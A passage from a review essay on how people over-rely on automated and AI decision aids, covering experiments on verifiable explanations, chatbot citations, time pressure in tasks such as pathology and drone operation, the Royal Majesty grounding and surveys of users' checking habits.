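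This is plausible, but it also shows how easily the cost-benefit account can be made to fit a failure. The maze studies were better tests because Vasconcelos and colleagues registered most of their predictions in advance. The studies show that an easier check can reduce over-reliance, but not how often it will do so in ordinary work.

### Explanations that allow a check

A drawn route differs from most explanations of AI decisions, which describe how the system reached its answer, for instance by listing the facts that counted most. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that this is the wrong thing to explain to someone making a decision, because an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer.

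They compare the maze to what computer scientists call an NP-complete problem, where finding a solution may take exponentially long but checking one is quick. One example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each connection once. If an aid does the searching and leaves the person a quick check, the two together can do better than either alone.

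By this argument, even a poor aid can be useful. Fok and Weld imagine someone who identifies 80% of images correctly and an AI that identifies only 10%. If she can always tell when the AI is right, she accepts those answers and identifies the rest herself, and her accuracy rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

Highlighting the text that supports an answer can let a reader check the answer in one task but not in another. A system asked where Einstein was born might highlight a sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia saying that he was born in Ulm, and that sentence is enough to confirm the answer. A system asked whether a film review is positive might wrongly answer yes and highlight the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The review goes on to call the film terrible, but the reader can only discover this by reading the rest, so she still has to do the original task herself.

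If the false metformin alert had included a message that the system gave most weight to the patient's age and diabetes, the message might have accurately described how the system works, but the doctor still couldn't have used it to check whether the patient's kidneys were too weak for the drug. She could have checked that if the alert had shown the blood result and the safe limit.

Some checks can confirm an answer but not rule it out. If a drawn route crosses a wall, that route fails, but there may be another way to the same exit. Fok and Weld add that a small change to the question could make the drawing useless. If people had to say which of three exits was nearest, a route to one exit would not rule out a shorter route to another. They conjecture that drawing the shortest route to each of the three exits would help.

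Fok and Weld support their argument with 29 results from earlier experiments. In five of these, they judged that the explanation let people check the AI's recommendation, and in all five the person and the AI together outperformed either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's recommendation and confidence score were enough without an explanation.

The pattern may look neater than it is because Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed a check, so the doubt about Lyell and Coiera's ratings applies here too. For example, two of the experiments used multiple-choice questions about long texts, with written arguments as explanations. Fok and Weld classed the arguments as checkable in the successful experiment, where they were interactive, and as uncheckable in the unsuccessful one. There may be good reasons for this, but independent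 raters might not have classed them the same way.

An explanation can also reduce over-reliance without making the person and the AI together more accurate than either alone. If an AI is far more accurate than its users, an explanation could help them catch some of its errors and still leave the pair less accurate than the AI alone.

### Explanations that people find convincing

An explanation that people cannot check may be worse than none, because it can make a wrong answer more convincing. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe work by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations, even ones written by humans, seemed to make people rely more on both right and wrong predictions. Fok and Weld cite several experiments in which simply showing an explanation raised trust, in one case regardless of the explanation's quality.

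These findings are compatible with Fok and Weld's argument, because the explanations involved offered no good way to check the answer. They are harder to reconcile with a simple account in which people weigh effort against gain. On that account, an explanation that doesn't make checking easier should leave behaviour unchanged, as the written directions did in the maze studies. For people to accept more wrong answers, they must also come to think that the aid, or the particular answer, is more reliable.

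The difference may arise because a fluent paragraph about why an answer is right can persuade people in a way that a list of turns cannot. If so, adding a written justification to an alert could increase over-reliance even though the evidence is no harder to reach than before.

### When the task gets harder too

In many experiments, checking the aid and doing the task become harder together, which makes the results harder to interpret. Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2023), in *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle*, reviewed 127 papers from 2019 to 2022 in which people made decisions with AI. They rated each task by how many pieces of information it needed, how many steps it took, and whether either changed along the way. Few of the papers had varied or controlled task complexity.

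Experiments that varied task complexity had mixed results. According to Salimzadeh and colleagues, Bansal and colleagues found that people and AI performed worse together as the number of facts in each case grew. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people had more trouble spotting a model's errors when they saw more of the facts it used. Tolmeijer and colleagues compared two levels of complexity and found no effect on performance, perhaps because people learned as they went.

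Adding facts changes both the task and the checking, so worse performance need not mean more over-reliance. Welzel and Vincent mention a contrasting result from Toker and Akgun, who found that people used less AI-generated text as writing tasks became more demanding. However, that result measures how much people used the AI, not how many of its errors they accepted.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, compared the same tasks with and without an aid. In the first of two experiments, 36 students saw shapes between an ellipse and a circle and had two seconds to decide which each one resembled more. Some shapes were nearly halfway between the two, which made them harder to judge. In separate sessions, the students had an aid that was right 82% of the time, an aid that was right 50% of the time, and no aid. They could check the aid only by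 looking at the shape, so a harder shape made both the task and the check harder.

Wrong advice did more damage when the shapes were hard. Accuracy was about 8 percentage points lower with wrong advice than with right advice on hard shapes, and about 4 points lower on easy ones. Part of each gap reflects the benefit of right advice, so the gaps don't measure over-reliance alone. But Zhang and colleagues may have underestimated the harm. They excluded four students who scored below 50% on hard shapes when the more reliable aid was wrong, because they judged that these students were not engaging with the task. Strong over-reliance would also produce such scores.

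Zhang and colleagues were mainly interested in decision efficiency, which they measured by comparing how quickly people responded with and without the aid:

C(t) = ln F(t, unaided) / ln F(t, aided)

Here F(t) is the share of responses that people have made by time t. Suppose people have made 50% of their responses by 600 milliseconds without the aid and 60% with it. Then C is ln 0.5 / ln 0.6, or about 1.36. A value above 1 means the aid speeds people up, and a value below 1 means it slows them down.

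In the first experiment, overall efficiency did not differ reliably from 1, except when the aid was wrong about an easy shape, which slowed people down. Efficiency was somewhat higher on hard shapes than on easy ones. In the second experiment, another 36 students worked with each of the two aids and without an aid, in random order, and difficulty no longer affected efficiency. Wrong advice slowed them on easy and hard shapes alike, and it again reduced accuracy more on the hard ones.

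So the students followed wrong advice on hard shapes even though it saved them no time. This does not fit the idea that people rely on an aid to avoid the effort of checking, but the students had hardly any effort to avoid, since they nearly always responded within a second and a half and were looking at the shape anyway. A doctor saves much more effort by not opening a patient's record. The students may have followed the aid because they were unsure of what they saw.

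### Citations and warnings from language models

A chatbot's answer can be hard to check because it may mix several claims in fluent prose, with no sign of which one is wrong. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed experiments in which people used chatbots for tasks such as choosing a car or looking up medical information. They found that source citations and noticeable inconsistencies fairly consistently reduced people's reliance on wrong answers. Explanations alone could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers.

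In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who received an explanation thought the answer was better, asked fewer follow-up questions and relied more on wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. A citation, by contrast, makes checking easier because it gives people somewhere to look.

An inconsistency within the answer makes checking even easier. If a chatbot gives the maximum daily dose of a drug as 2 grams and then recommends 1 gram three times a day, a reader can see that something is wrong without opening another page. Adding a citation or a contradiction changes how hard the answer is to check, but leaves the reader's question the same.

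According to Welzel and Vincent, people in Kim and colleagues' experiment were less likely to accept wrong answers when they saw sources. If citations worked by making an answer look scholarly, people would have accepted more wrong answers. Welzel and Vincent also warn that language models can invent sources. A reader who trusts a reference without opening it could be worse off than one who saw no reference.

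A general warning that a system can make mistakes does not make its output easier to check. Blanchard and colleagues found the evidence for such warnings weak and mixed. In an experiment by Kıyak and colleagues, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Spearing and colleagues tested measures that drew attention to sources, which does not necessarily make a claim easier to check. People became more sceptical of AI in general but were no less influenced by the specific falsehoods it produced.

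More specific information appears to help. When Cabrera and colleagues told people where an AI system tended to fail, they got better at detecting its errors in three kinds of task. Each check took as much work as before, but people knew better which answers were worth checking. A general notice that the system sometimes makes mistakes doesn't help them choose which answers to check.

Most of these experiments recorded whether people accepted an answer, not how they decided. Blanchard and colleagues classify only six of the 18 studies in their table as examining verification. When people rely less on a wrong answer with a citation, they may have followed the link and found the error, or they may simply have become suspicious. Only the first is direct evidence that making checking easier works.

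Checking a linked source can also take a lot of reading. In *VArify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied a chatbot that answers questions about food and disease using a database drawn from more than 155,000 scientific papers. They first gave five students an ordinary chat window beside tables of the facts the system had retrieved, and planted errors such as swapping harmful and protective relationships between chemicals and diseases. The evidence was on the screen, but the students tended to settle on the chatbot's answer, trust the tables too much and struggle to follow chains of facts.

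Some errors were omissions. When someone asked why spinach was good for gout, the system recognised gout but did not look up spinach, and the only sign of this was a missing row in a table. To notice the error, the user had to think of what should have been there, as with a missing drug alert.

Lee and colleagues then built an interface that summarizes the evidence before showing the answer and links the answer to the facts behind it. Six people with experience in food science used it, and some traced discrepancies back to the system's evidence or to its interpretation of their question. The study cannot show that the interface reduced over-reliance, because no one used another version for comparison and the interface changed both how easily people could check the answer and when they saw it. The interface also could not help when the system had failed to retrieve a fact that the participants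 did not know themselves.

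## Experiments under time pressure

Nobody in the maze or prescribing experiments had a deadline for each decision, but many people who use decision aids at work do. A deadline can lead a doctor to accept the false metformin alert in three ways. She may open the blood result but have to decide before she has worked out what it means. She may defer to the system and strike the drug off without looking at the result. Or the deadline may make her own judgement so much worse that following the alert becomes the better choice.

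People who defer to an aid because time pressure has worsened their own judgement are not over-trusting it. As an invented example, suppose a doctor working alone judges 90 out of 100 cases correctly when she has plenty of time but only 65 when she is rushed, and the system judges 80 correctly. She should then follow the system only when she is rushed. She will accept all 20 of its errors, but she would have made 35 on her own. She is also not over-relying on the system if the deadline is too short for anyone to finish checking its answer.

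An experiment can distinguish over-trust from sensible deference only if it includes an unaided group working under the same deadline and an aid that is sometimes wrong. If the aid were always right, people who accepted its advice more often would make better decisions.

### A few seconds to decide

In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) varied both the time people had and the reliability of the aid. People looked for targets in a simulated drone task, and those under time pressure depended more on the aid than those who had longer to evaluate its recommendations. This improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable, but when it was unreliable, time pressure made performance worse. Over-reliance may explain only part of that loss, because time pressure would probably have made people miss more targets even without an aid.

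A related experiment by Rice and Keller, also from 2009, found that a deadline can correct people's tendency to trust an aid too little. According to *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure they tended to follow it, and did at least as well as the aid. The follow-up found this benefit only when the target was hard to find. This makes sense because people who can easily see the target have less to gain from following the aid.

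Luggage screening gave a different result. Rieger and Manzey (2020) gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray image, working alone, with a highly reliable aid or with an unreliable one. Later papers seem to conflict on the outcome. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével et al., 2025) reports that people agreed with many of the aid's wrong recommendations. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz et al., 2024) cites the same experiment as evidence that people rely less on a system when time is short.

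People under time pressure can accept many wrong recommendations and still accept fewer than they would with more time, so both descriptions can be true. Salatino and colleagues also report that time pressure affected performance whether or not people had an aid. Someone who always followed the aid would perform as well as it did, however little time they had, so the participants were probably still relying on their own hurried look at the image.

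Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* (2024), found clearer signs of over-reliance. Their participants assigned unmanned vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting an aid's advice, and had either 25 or 12 seconds for each decision. With 12 seconds, they used the aid less accurately and, according to Salatino and colleagues, caught fewer of its errors. They also reported a higher workload. People who had given up checking would have had less to do, so the higher workload suggests that the participants were still trying to check the advice but ran out of time.

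Tatasciore and Loft also varied how much of the aid's reasoning the display showed. People used the aid more accurately when they saw more of its reasoning, but this did not cancel the harm from the shorter deadline. Making an aid easier to check is therefore still worthwhile when time is short, though it may not make up for the lost time.

Salatino and colleagues found no effect of time pressure on decisions. They had 36 military cadets and officers play drone operators who decided whether to attack, with 15 or 4 seconds for each decision, with and without AI advice. Only the type of scenario affected how often they attacked. In the scenarios with a clear answer, participants attacked in 96% of cases where an attack was justified and 2% where it was not, which left little room for other factors to have an effect. In the morally difficult scenarios they attacked 60% of the time, but these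 had no agreed right answer against which to measure over-reliance.

Participants felt slightly less responsible when they had 4 seconds to decide than when they had 15, with average ratings of 70.8 and 73.3 on a scale from −100 to 100. Salatino and colleagues see this as support for the idea that time pressure may lead to over-reliance. But people can feel less responsible for a decision without accepting wrong advice, and having so little time is a good reason to feel that way.

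### Advice before or after a first answer

The effect of a deadline also seems to depend on whether people have already reached an answer when the advice arrives. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) had people do spatial reasoning tasks and estimate numbers of objects, first alone and then again after seeing an AI's suggestion. The researchers separately limited the time for the first answer and the time for weighing the suggestion.

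Shortening the time before the first answer had different effects in different tasks. Shortening the time to weigh the AI's suggestion made people less likely to follow it, the opposite of what one would expect if pressure simply made people defer. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, and they generally stuck to it. Changing an answer takes some thought, so people without time to think may keep the one they already have.

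If that is right, a deadline should increase over-reliance most when the AI's answer comes first. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023) compared the two orders in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. Their online participants prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a list of logical rules to each alien's symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%. The researchers counted an answer as over-reliance if it matched the AI's and was not the best one.

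People under time pressure saw one timer for the whole session and another that started at 60 seconds for each alien. The second timer turned orange, then red, but people could go on working after it reached zero. In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes each, either with or without the timers:

| What people saw | Over-reliance, no timers | Over-reliance, timers | Accuracy, no timers | Accuracy, timers | Seconds per alien, no timers | Seconds per alien, timers |
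|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 |
| AI's answer first | 41% | 59% | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 |
| AI's answer after their own | 36% | 44% | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 |
| A random mix of these | 50% | 44% | 0.73 | 0.73 | 76 | 54 |

(An inferior medicine earned half a point for accuracy.)

When the AI's answer came first, the timers increased over-reliance by 18 percentage points, a statistically reliable difference. When people answered alone first, over-reliance rose by only 8 points, which Swaroop and colleagues call marginal. With the random mix, it fell slightly.

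Some of the 18-point increase may be coincidence. Unaided people chose worse medicines when hurried, so hurried people with the AI would sometimes have picked its inferior answer anyway. But the same should be true of those who answered alone before seeing the AI's advice, and their figure rose by only 8 points, so coincidence probably explains less than half of the increase.

The timers also probably didn't force people to abandon a check they would otherwise have finished. People who saw the AI's answer first took 41 seconds on average, though the timer allowed 60 and nothing happened when it ran out. The AI's explanation may have encouraged them to stop early, because it named a symptom that led to the recommended medicine. The explanation was easy to confirm, but it didn't show whether another medicine was better.

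Deferring to the AI also became a better choice under time pressure. The AI's accuracy was 0.70, compared with 0.66 for unaided people without timers and 0.51 for unaided people with them. People who saw the AI's answer first scored 0.74 under pressure, higher than the AI alone, so they can't have accepted all of its answers.

Participants also got much more done with the timers. Multiplying the averages gives about 22 points in 20 minutes with the timers and 12 without them. The task was to treat aliens correctly and get through as many as possible, so accepting a few more bad recommendations was a worthwhile tradeoff. In the cost-benefit model of checking, time had become more valuable because other aliens were waiting. A hospital may not want its doctors to make the same tradeoff, because each patient needs the right drug however many others the doctor sees.

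An earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, with 159 people, did not find this effect. Each person worked through four five-minute blocks, with timers in every other block. When the AI's answer came first, over-reliance was 51% without timers and 56% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After working with timers, people kept up much the same pace without them, which would have made the blocks with and without timers more alike. This is a reasonable explanation, and it is why the researchers gave each person only one condition in the larger experiment. Still, the evidence for the effect comes from only one of the two experiments.

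If the habit of hurrying persists, a doctor who learns to skim alerts on a busy shift may keep skimming them on a quiet one. However, the earlier experiment lasted only 20 minutes, so it can't show how long such a habit would last.

### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

Rosbach and colleagues gave 28 trained pathology staff a task from their own work, estimating the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Some genetic tests are reliable only if that percentage is at least 25%, so an estimate on the wrong side of the threshold can lead to the wrong treatment. The participants first made all the estimates alone. Two weeks later, they repeated the task with estimates from a real AI system, which was accurate for about half of the images. In each session, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

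Rosbach and colleagues counted a case as automation bias when an expert working without the AI had been on the correct side of the 25% line but moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This excludes errors the expert had made alone.

| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI, in percentage points | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI, in percentage points | 11.7 | 12.2 |
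| Correct estimates overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those overturned estimates, in percentage points | 19.4 | 27.8 |

The bias occurred exactly as often with the countdown as without it, in about 7% of estimates. There were so few cases that a moderate effect, such as a rise from 7% to 11%, would also fit the data. If the estimates are treated as independent, which is only roughly right, the 95% range for the effect of time pressure runs from a drop of about 4 percentage points to a rise of about 4.

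When wrong advice overturned a correct estimate, the resulting error was about 8 points larger with the countdown. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made the bias more severe but not more frequent. They described the difference in error size but did not test it. With 19 cases on each side, a rough 95% range runs from 4 points smaller to 21 points larger with the countdown, so the difference could be due to chance.

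Time pressure could make errors larger without making them more frequent. Suppose the true share of tumour cells is 15%, an expert's own estimate is 20% and the AI's is 60%. If she moves halfway towards the AI's estimate, she answers 40%. If pressure makes her move 60% of the way, she answers 44%. Both answers are on the wrong side of the cut-off and each counts as one case of bias, but 44% is further from the truth.

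The 7% is a share of all the aided estimates, including those where the AI was right, so wrong advice must have overturned a larger share of the correct estimates it contradicted. But some experts would have changed a correct estimate to a wrong one even without advice, because people rarely give the same number when they estimate the same image twice. A control group that made both sets of estimates without the AI would have shown how many.

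The experts seldom deferred to the AI, switching to its side of the 25% line in 67 of the 560 aided estimates. Those switches corrected an error in 29 cases and created one in 38. Their estimates were still closer to the truth on average with the AI than without it.

Other evidence that pressure increased reliance comes from a score that compares how far an expert moved from her first estimate with how far she remained from the AI's. It rose from 0.49 without the countdown to 0.55 with it, and this difference was statistically significant. The score is

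|final − first| / (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

An expert scores 0 if she repeats her first answer and 1 if she adopts the AI's. The score ignores direction, so moving away from the AI's answer also raises it. If her first estimate was 40% and the AI's was 60%, she scores 0.17 for a final estimate of 35% and 0.25 for one of 30%. Hurried estimates probably vary more from one session to the next, which could raise the score even if nobody relied more on the AI.

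Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, acknowledge this weakness and also analyse the same data with a statistical model that predicts each final estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's. The AI's estimate had nearly as much weight as the expert's own. Its weight increased under the countdown but remained slightly lower than that of the expert's estimate. Experts with more experience, and those who had been more confident when working alone, relied on the AI less.

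This model takes direction into account, so it is better evidence that pressure drew people towards the AI. However, a hurried first estimate is a poorer guide to what the expert sees in the image. Because the AI's estimate also reflects what is in the image, the model may attribute some of the weight of the expert's own judgement to the AI.

Giving advice more weight is not necessarily a mistake, either. Rosbach and colleagues note that moving about halfway towards independent, well-intentioned advice is generally rational. The experts' own estimates were worse under the countdown, so it made sense to rely more on the AI. They over-relied on it only if they gave it more weight than its accuracy justified, and a larger average weight doesn't show that they did.

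### What people stop doing when time is short

A deadline could make people check less in particular, or it could make them do everything faster. If it mainly reduced checking, people with an aid should speed up more than people without one, because only those with an aid have an answer to fall back on. In the larger experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people without the AI became 49% faster with the timers, and people who saw its answer first became 46% faster. In the earlier experiment, the unaided group sped up more than the aided one.

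So the timers seem to have made everyone hurry, including people who had no aid to check. An unaided person who stops early has to guess, while someone with an aid can accept its answer. The same haste would then appear as lower accuracy in the unaided group and as over-reliance in the aided group. However, average times cannot show whether people read every rule more quickly or skipped some.

Time spent is also an imperfect sign of checking. In a study of clinical annotation by Levy and colleagues, described by Swaroop and colleagues, people spent longer on cases where the AI's recommendation was wrong than on cases where it was right, but were still less accurate on them. They may have sensed that something was off without being able to say what. Swaroop and colleagues also cite a study by Rastogi and colleagues in which more time did make people's answers depend less on the AI's recommendation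 and more on their own knowledge.

Some recent experiments have recorded what people do over longer periods. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to imagine they were on a city council and write an essay on whether to accept a company's offer to settle a water pollution case. Participants had seven documents, some irrelevant or untrustworthy, and either 10 or 30 minutes. Most also had a chatbot that could answer questions about the documents. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgements about which sources to trust, and lost points for errors.

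| When the chatbot was available | Average essay score, 10 minutes | Average essay score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People given 10 minutes wrote better essays if they had the chatbot from the start than if they got it only near the end. Among people given 30 minutes, those who started alone tended to do better, though no single difference between the 30-minute groups was statistically reliable. The evidence was much clearer that the effect of the chatbot's timing depended on how much time people had.

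According to the logs, people who started alone looked at many more documents while writing when they had 30 minutes instead of 10, but those who had the chatbot from the start looked at hardly any more. A shortage of time can't explain why the chatbot group looked at so few documents even with 30 minutes. They also remembered less, and people who had the chatbot throughout were worse at judging which documents to trust than people who never had it.

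This suggests that giving people more time to check an aid may not be enough if they already have its answer. It is not evidence of over-reliance, because the experiment did not vary whether the chatbot was right, and Zhi and colleagues found no case in their tests where it misrepresented a document. The order also mattered in the alien experiment, but there the difference between the two orders appeared under time pressure. In this experiment, people who had the chatbot first did not benefit from having more time.

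Several studies show that people use automation more when they are short of time, but not that they accept more of its errors. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (2009), Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had people match missiles to missions with the help of an automated planner, and changed the time requirements towards the end. People used the planner significantly more often under time pressure, but the way they solved the problem did not detectably change. They may have used it for the same steps as before.

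Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, recorded the keystrokes, clicks and screens of 40 experienced programmers who built web applications with AI tools of their choice in either one hour or four. From these records they estimated how many steps each person would have needed without AI, and what share of those steps the AI had saved. That share is the person's score, so someone who takes 7 steps instead of 10 scores 0.3. The average score was 0.45 with the one-hour limit and 0.31 with the four-hour limit.

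Programmers with one hour also reused the AI's output more directly and had fewer exchanges with it. This could mean they questioned it less, but the study did not count the errors they accepted. The steps the AI saved included planning and writing code as well as checking it, so a higher score doesn't show that checking suffered most. Padmakumar and colleagues were mainly testing their measure and chose a deadline because earlier studies had linked time pressure to reliance.

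Programmers who left more of the work to the AI generally understood their finished code less well. But some who relied on it quite heavily still understood their code well, because they had used it to learn about parts of the task that were new to them.

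## Surveys, workplace studies and accident reports

In most of the experiments, people used an aid for no more than a few hours, and the researchers decided when it would be wrong. At work, people may use the same aid for years and rarely encounter an error. An accident report can reconstruct one missed error in detail, but it can't show how often people catch similar ones. A survey covers more people but records only what they say about their checking. Workplace records show what people did, but usually not whether the aid was wrong at the time.

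### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board when it ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue cost about $7 million. In *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the US National Transportation Safety Board named the officers' over-reliance on automated navigation as one of the probable causes.

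About 52 minutes after the ship left port, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose and the receiver lost the satellite signal. It then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its speed and heading without accounting for drift from wind and current. The autopilot's designers had not programmed it to detect this switch, so it kept steering by the estimates. The map on the bridge showed the ship on its planned track while the wind and sea pushed it west for more than 30 hours.

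The officers had two checks, but neither could reveal the error. They plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, but took the coordinates from the same GPS receiver. They also relied on an alarm that sounded if the GPS position and the autopilot's own estimate differed by more than 200 metres. Once the receiver was using dead reckoning, both positions came from the same speed and heading data, so they agreed however far the ship drifted.

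Other checks could have revealed the problem:

| Available check | What it required | Why it did not reveal the error |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the GPS receiver | Reading the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen in the chart room, behind the main console | The officers knew what the letters meant but said they had not seen them |
| Position from Loran-C, a radio system with transmitters on land | Comparing two sets of coordinates in the chart room | The officers treated Loran-C as a backup, and no procedure required the comparison |
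| Depth of the water | Setting an alarm to 3 metres, or pressing a button to show the depth on the console | The alarm was still at 0, its harbour setting, and nobody noticed |
| Buoy at the entrance to the shipping lanes | Identifying it by eye | Glare hid it from the chief officer, but radar showed an object where he expected the buoy |
| Next buoy in the lanes | Finding it by eye or on radar | The second officer did not find it, but thought the radar might have missed it and told the captain he had seen it |
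| Nantucket itself | Switching the radar range from 6 to 12 miles | No procedure set the range, and the map showed the ship on course |
| Unexpected lights and discoloured water | Looking for an explanation on the chart | The second officer acknowledged the lookouts' reports but took no action |

Each of these checks took only a few steps. The NTSB concluded that the depth alarm alone might have given the second officer as much as 40 minutes' warning. The officers also had few obvious distractions. The weather was clear, the sea was calm, and the second officer had slept normally and had two lookouts with him. In the NTSB's account, the officers were passively monitoring a system and did not have too much to do.

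The accident therefore fits the finding that people monitor reliable automation poorly better than it fits either side of the dispute about multitasking and difficult checks. The GPS had worked well for more than three years, and its occasional failures had usually set off a loud alarm and made the map jump about. The alarm did not sound this time, and the NTSB suggests that the officers had come to rely on it and stopped watching for the letters that showed the receiver's status.

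The cost-benefit account can explain this too. If an officer believes that the GPS never fails without an alarm, even a short walk to the chart room seems a waste of time. The failure was also harder to notice because the receiver's warning sound lasted only one second and the installer had not connected the receiver to a louder external alarm.

The effort of checking can't explain why the officers missed the letters on the receiver, though, because they were already going to the chart room every hour to read coordinates from the same screen. The NTSB concluded that they read the numbers without attending to the letters. Manzey and colleagues found something similar in their life-support experiments, where people looked at information without taking it in.

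The officers' accounts of their own checking are also hard to reconcile with the evidence. The chief officer testified that he had compared the GPS with Loran-C at 17:00 and 18:00 and found the two positions about a mile apart. At about 19:20, the ship passed what he took to be the entrance buoy. It was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles from the right one. The NTSB found no sign that Loran-C had malfunctioned and concluded that nobody had been deliberately comparing the two systems.

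### Hindsight and the word "complacency"

A table of missed checks makes the officers look more careless than they may have seemed at the time. It lists together clues that were spread over several hours and two watches, and leaves out everything that suggested the ship was on course. For example, the chief officer's radar target appeared at the time, bearing and distance he expected. The second officer may have seen odd lights on earlier voyages that turned out to mean nothing.

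Investigators also start with a ship that has run aground and work backwards. If officers on other ships skip the same checks and arrive safely, nobody writes a report. One accident report therefore can't show how often skipped checks lead to harm, or whether the grounded ship's officers checked less than most.

It also cannot show how much of the blame belongs to the automation, because there is no unaided crew for comparison. *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II*, an article in the trade magazine Professional Mariner, overstates its case when it objects that the NTSB focused on automation "to the virtual exclusion of basics". The NTSB criticised the officers' watchkeeping at length and listed the second officer's failure to act among the probable causes. But the article is partly right, because reporting a buoy that one has not seen is bad seamanship with or without GPS.

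Some researchers doubt that "complacency" can explain such an accident. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in *Human factors and folk models* (2004) that the word renames the outcome without explaining it. If an investigator calls officers complacent only because they missed a warning, and then says they missed it because they were complacent, the explanation is circular. It would also fit almost any accident, so no evidence could count against it.

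Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens defended trust, mental workload and similar concepts in a 2008 reply. They argued that researchers can distinguish these concepts from the performance they are meant to explain, measure them separately and use them to make predictions that could prove wrong. The early flight simulations, for example, could easily have shown that a steadily reliable routine made no difference to monitoring.

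The reply is convincing for experiments, where researchers can record how often people check before anything goes wrong. It is less convincing for the *Royal Majesty*, because nobody recorded where the officers were looking during the voyage. Moray and Inagaki's standard is also hard to apply. The cruise line told its officers to check the ship's position at least every 30 minutes, but not how, so even their instructions do not show how often they should have consulted Loran-C.

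The most useful part of the NTSB's account goes beyond "over-reliance" and explains why the error was easy to miss. The usual alarm didn't sound, the receiver was in another room and the hourly plot repeated the faulty data. These details give a shipping company much more to act on than the conclusion that the officers were complacent, because it can change each one and see whether officers notice failures sooner.

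### What people say about their own checking

Surveys suggest that many people who use AI check its answers at least sometimes. Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025), in *Alignment Debt*, surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria about the extra work of using systems that were not designed for their circumstances. Among people who had trouble with unreliable or locally irrelevant answers, 91.5% said they verified the AI's answers, compared with 80.8% of the others.

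These figures are much higher than the rates of checking in the prescribing experiment, but the two results don't necessarily conflict. Someone who checks one answer in 20 can truthfully say she verifies AI outputs, so a survey in which 90% of people say they check does not mean they check 90% of answers. People may also say they check because they know they should.

It is also unclear whether unreliable answers cause people to check. Frequent wrong answers are a good reason to check more, but people who check more also find more errors. Oyemike and colleagues found that people with more kinds of difficulty consulted more sources when they checked, but the correlation was weak (0.147, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

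Problems such as slow connections and expensive mobile data had little or no association with checking. This is somewhat surprising if people skip checks that take too much time or money, because a poor connection adds to both. But a question about whether people ever verify can't rule out such an effect, since people with expensive data might still check, only less often.

Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German institute about their use of AI three times over about six months. The share who used it every day rose from 52.4% to 95.7%, while people became less confident that they could prove their answers to harder problems were correct. On the most complex of four mathematical problems, 47.8% gave the right answer, but the share who believed they had was 34.6 percentage points higher.

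The study by Hümmer and colleagues is too small and loosely controlled to show that people use AI more as their ability to check it declines, although the results look like evidence of this. The three surveys had 21, 36 and 23 participants. Some people dropped out and others joined, and the share of students rose from 43% to 61%, so a change between surveys may reflect who answered. With 23 people, one different answer changes a percentage by more than four points. The researchers ran no statistical tests and describe the study as a pilot.

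AI use also rose unevenly. The share of people who said they used AI for difficult problems rose from 52.4% to 73.9%, but for complex problems it was about 48% in both the first and the last survey. Greater use of AI on complex problems is therefore unlikely to explain any loss of confidence in checking complex answers. Such a loss might be an improvement if people had previously overestimated how well they could check. Hümmer and colleagues asked people whether they could prove an answer, but did not test whether they could.

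People in the study may also have had a broad idea of what counts as checking. The share who used AI to check whether something was correct rose from 52.4% to 69.6%. Asking an AI system to check its own answer takes little effort, but it doesn't compare the answer with independent information. The hourly plot on the *Royal Majesty* also lacked an independent check.

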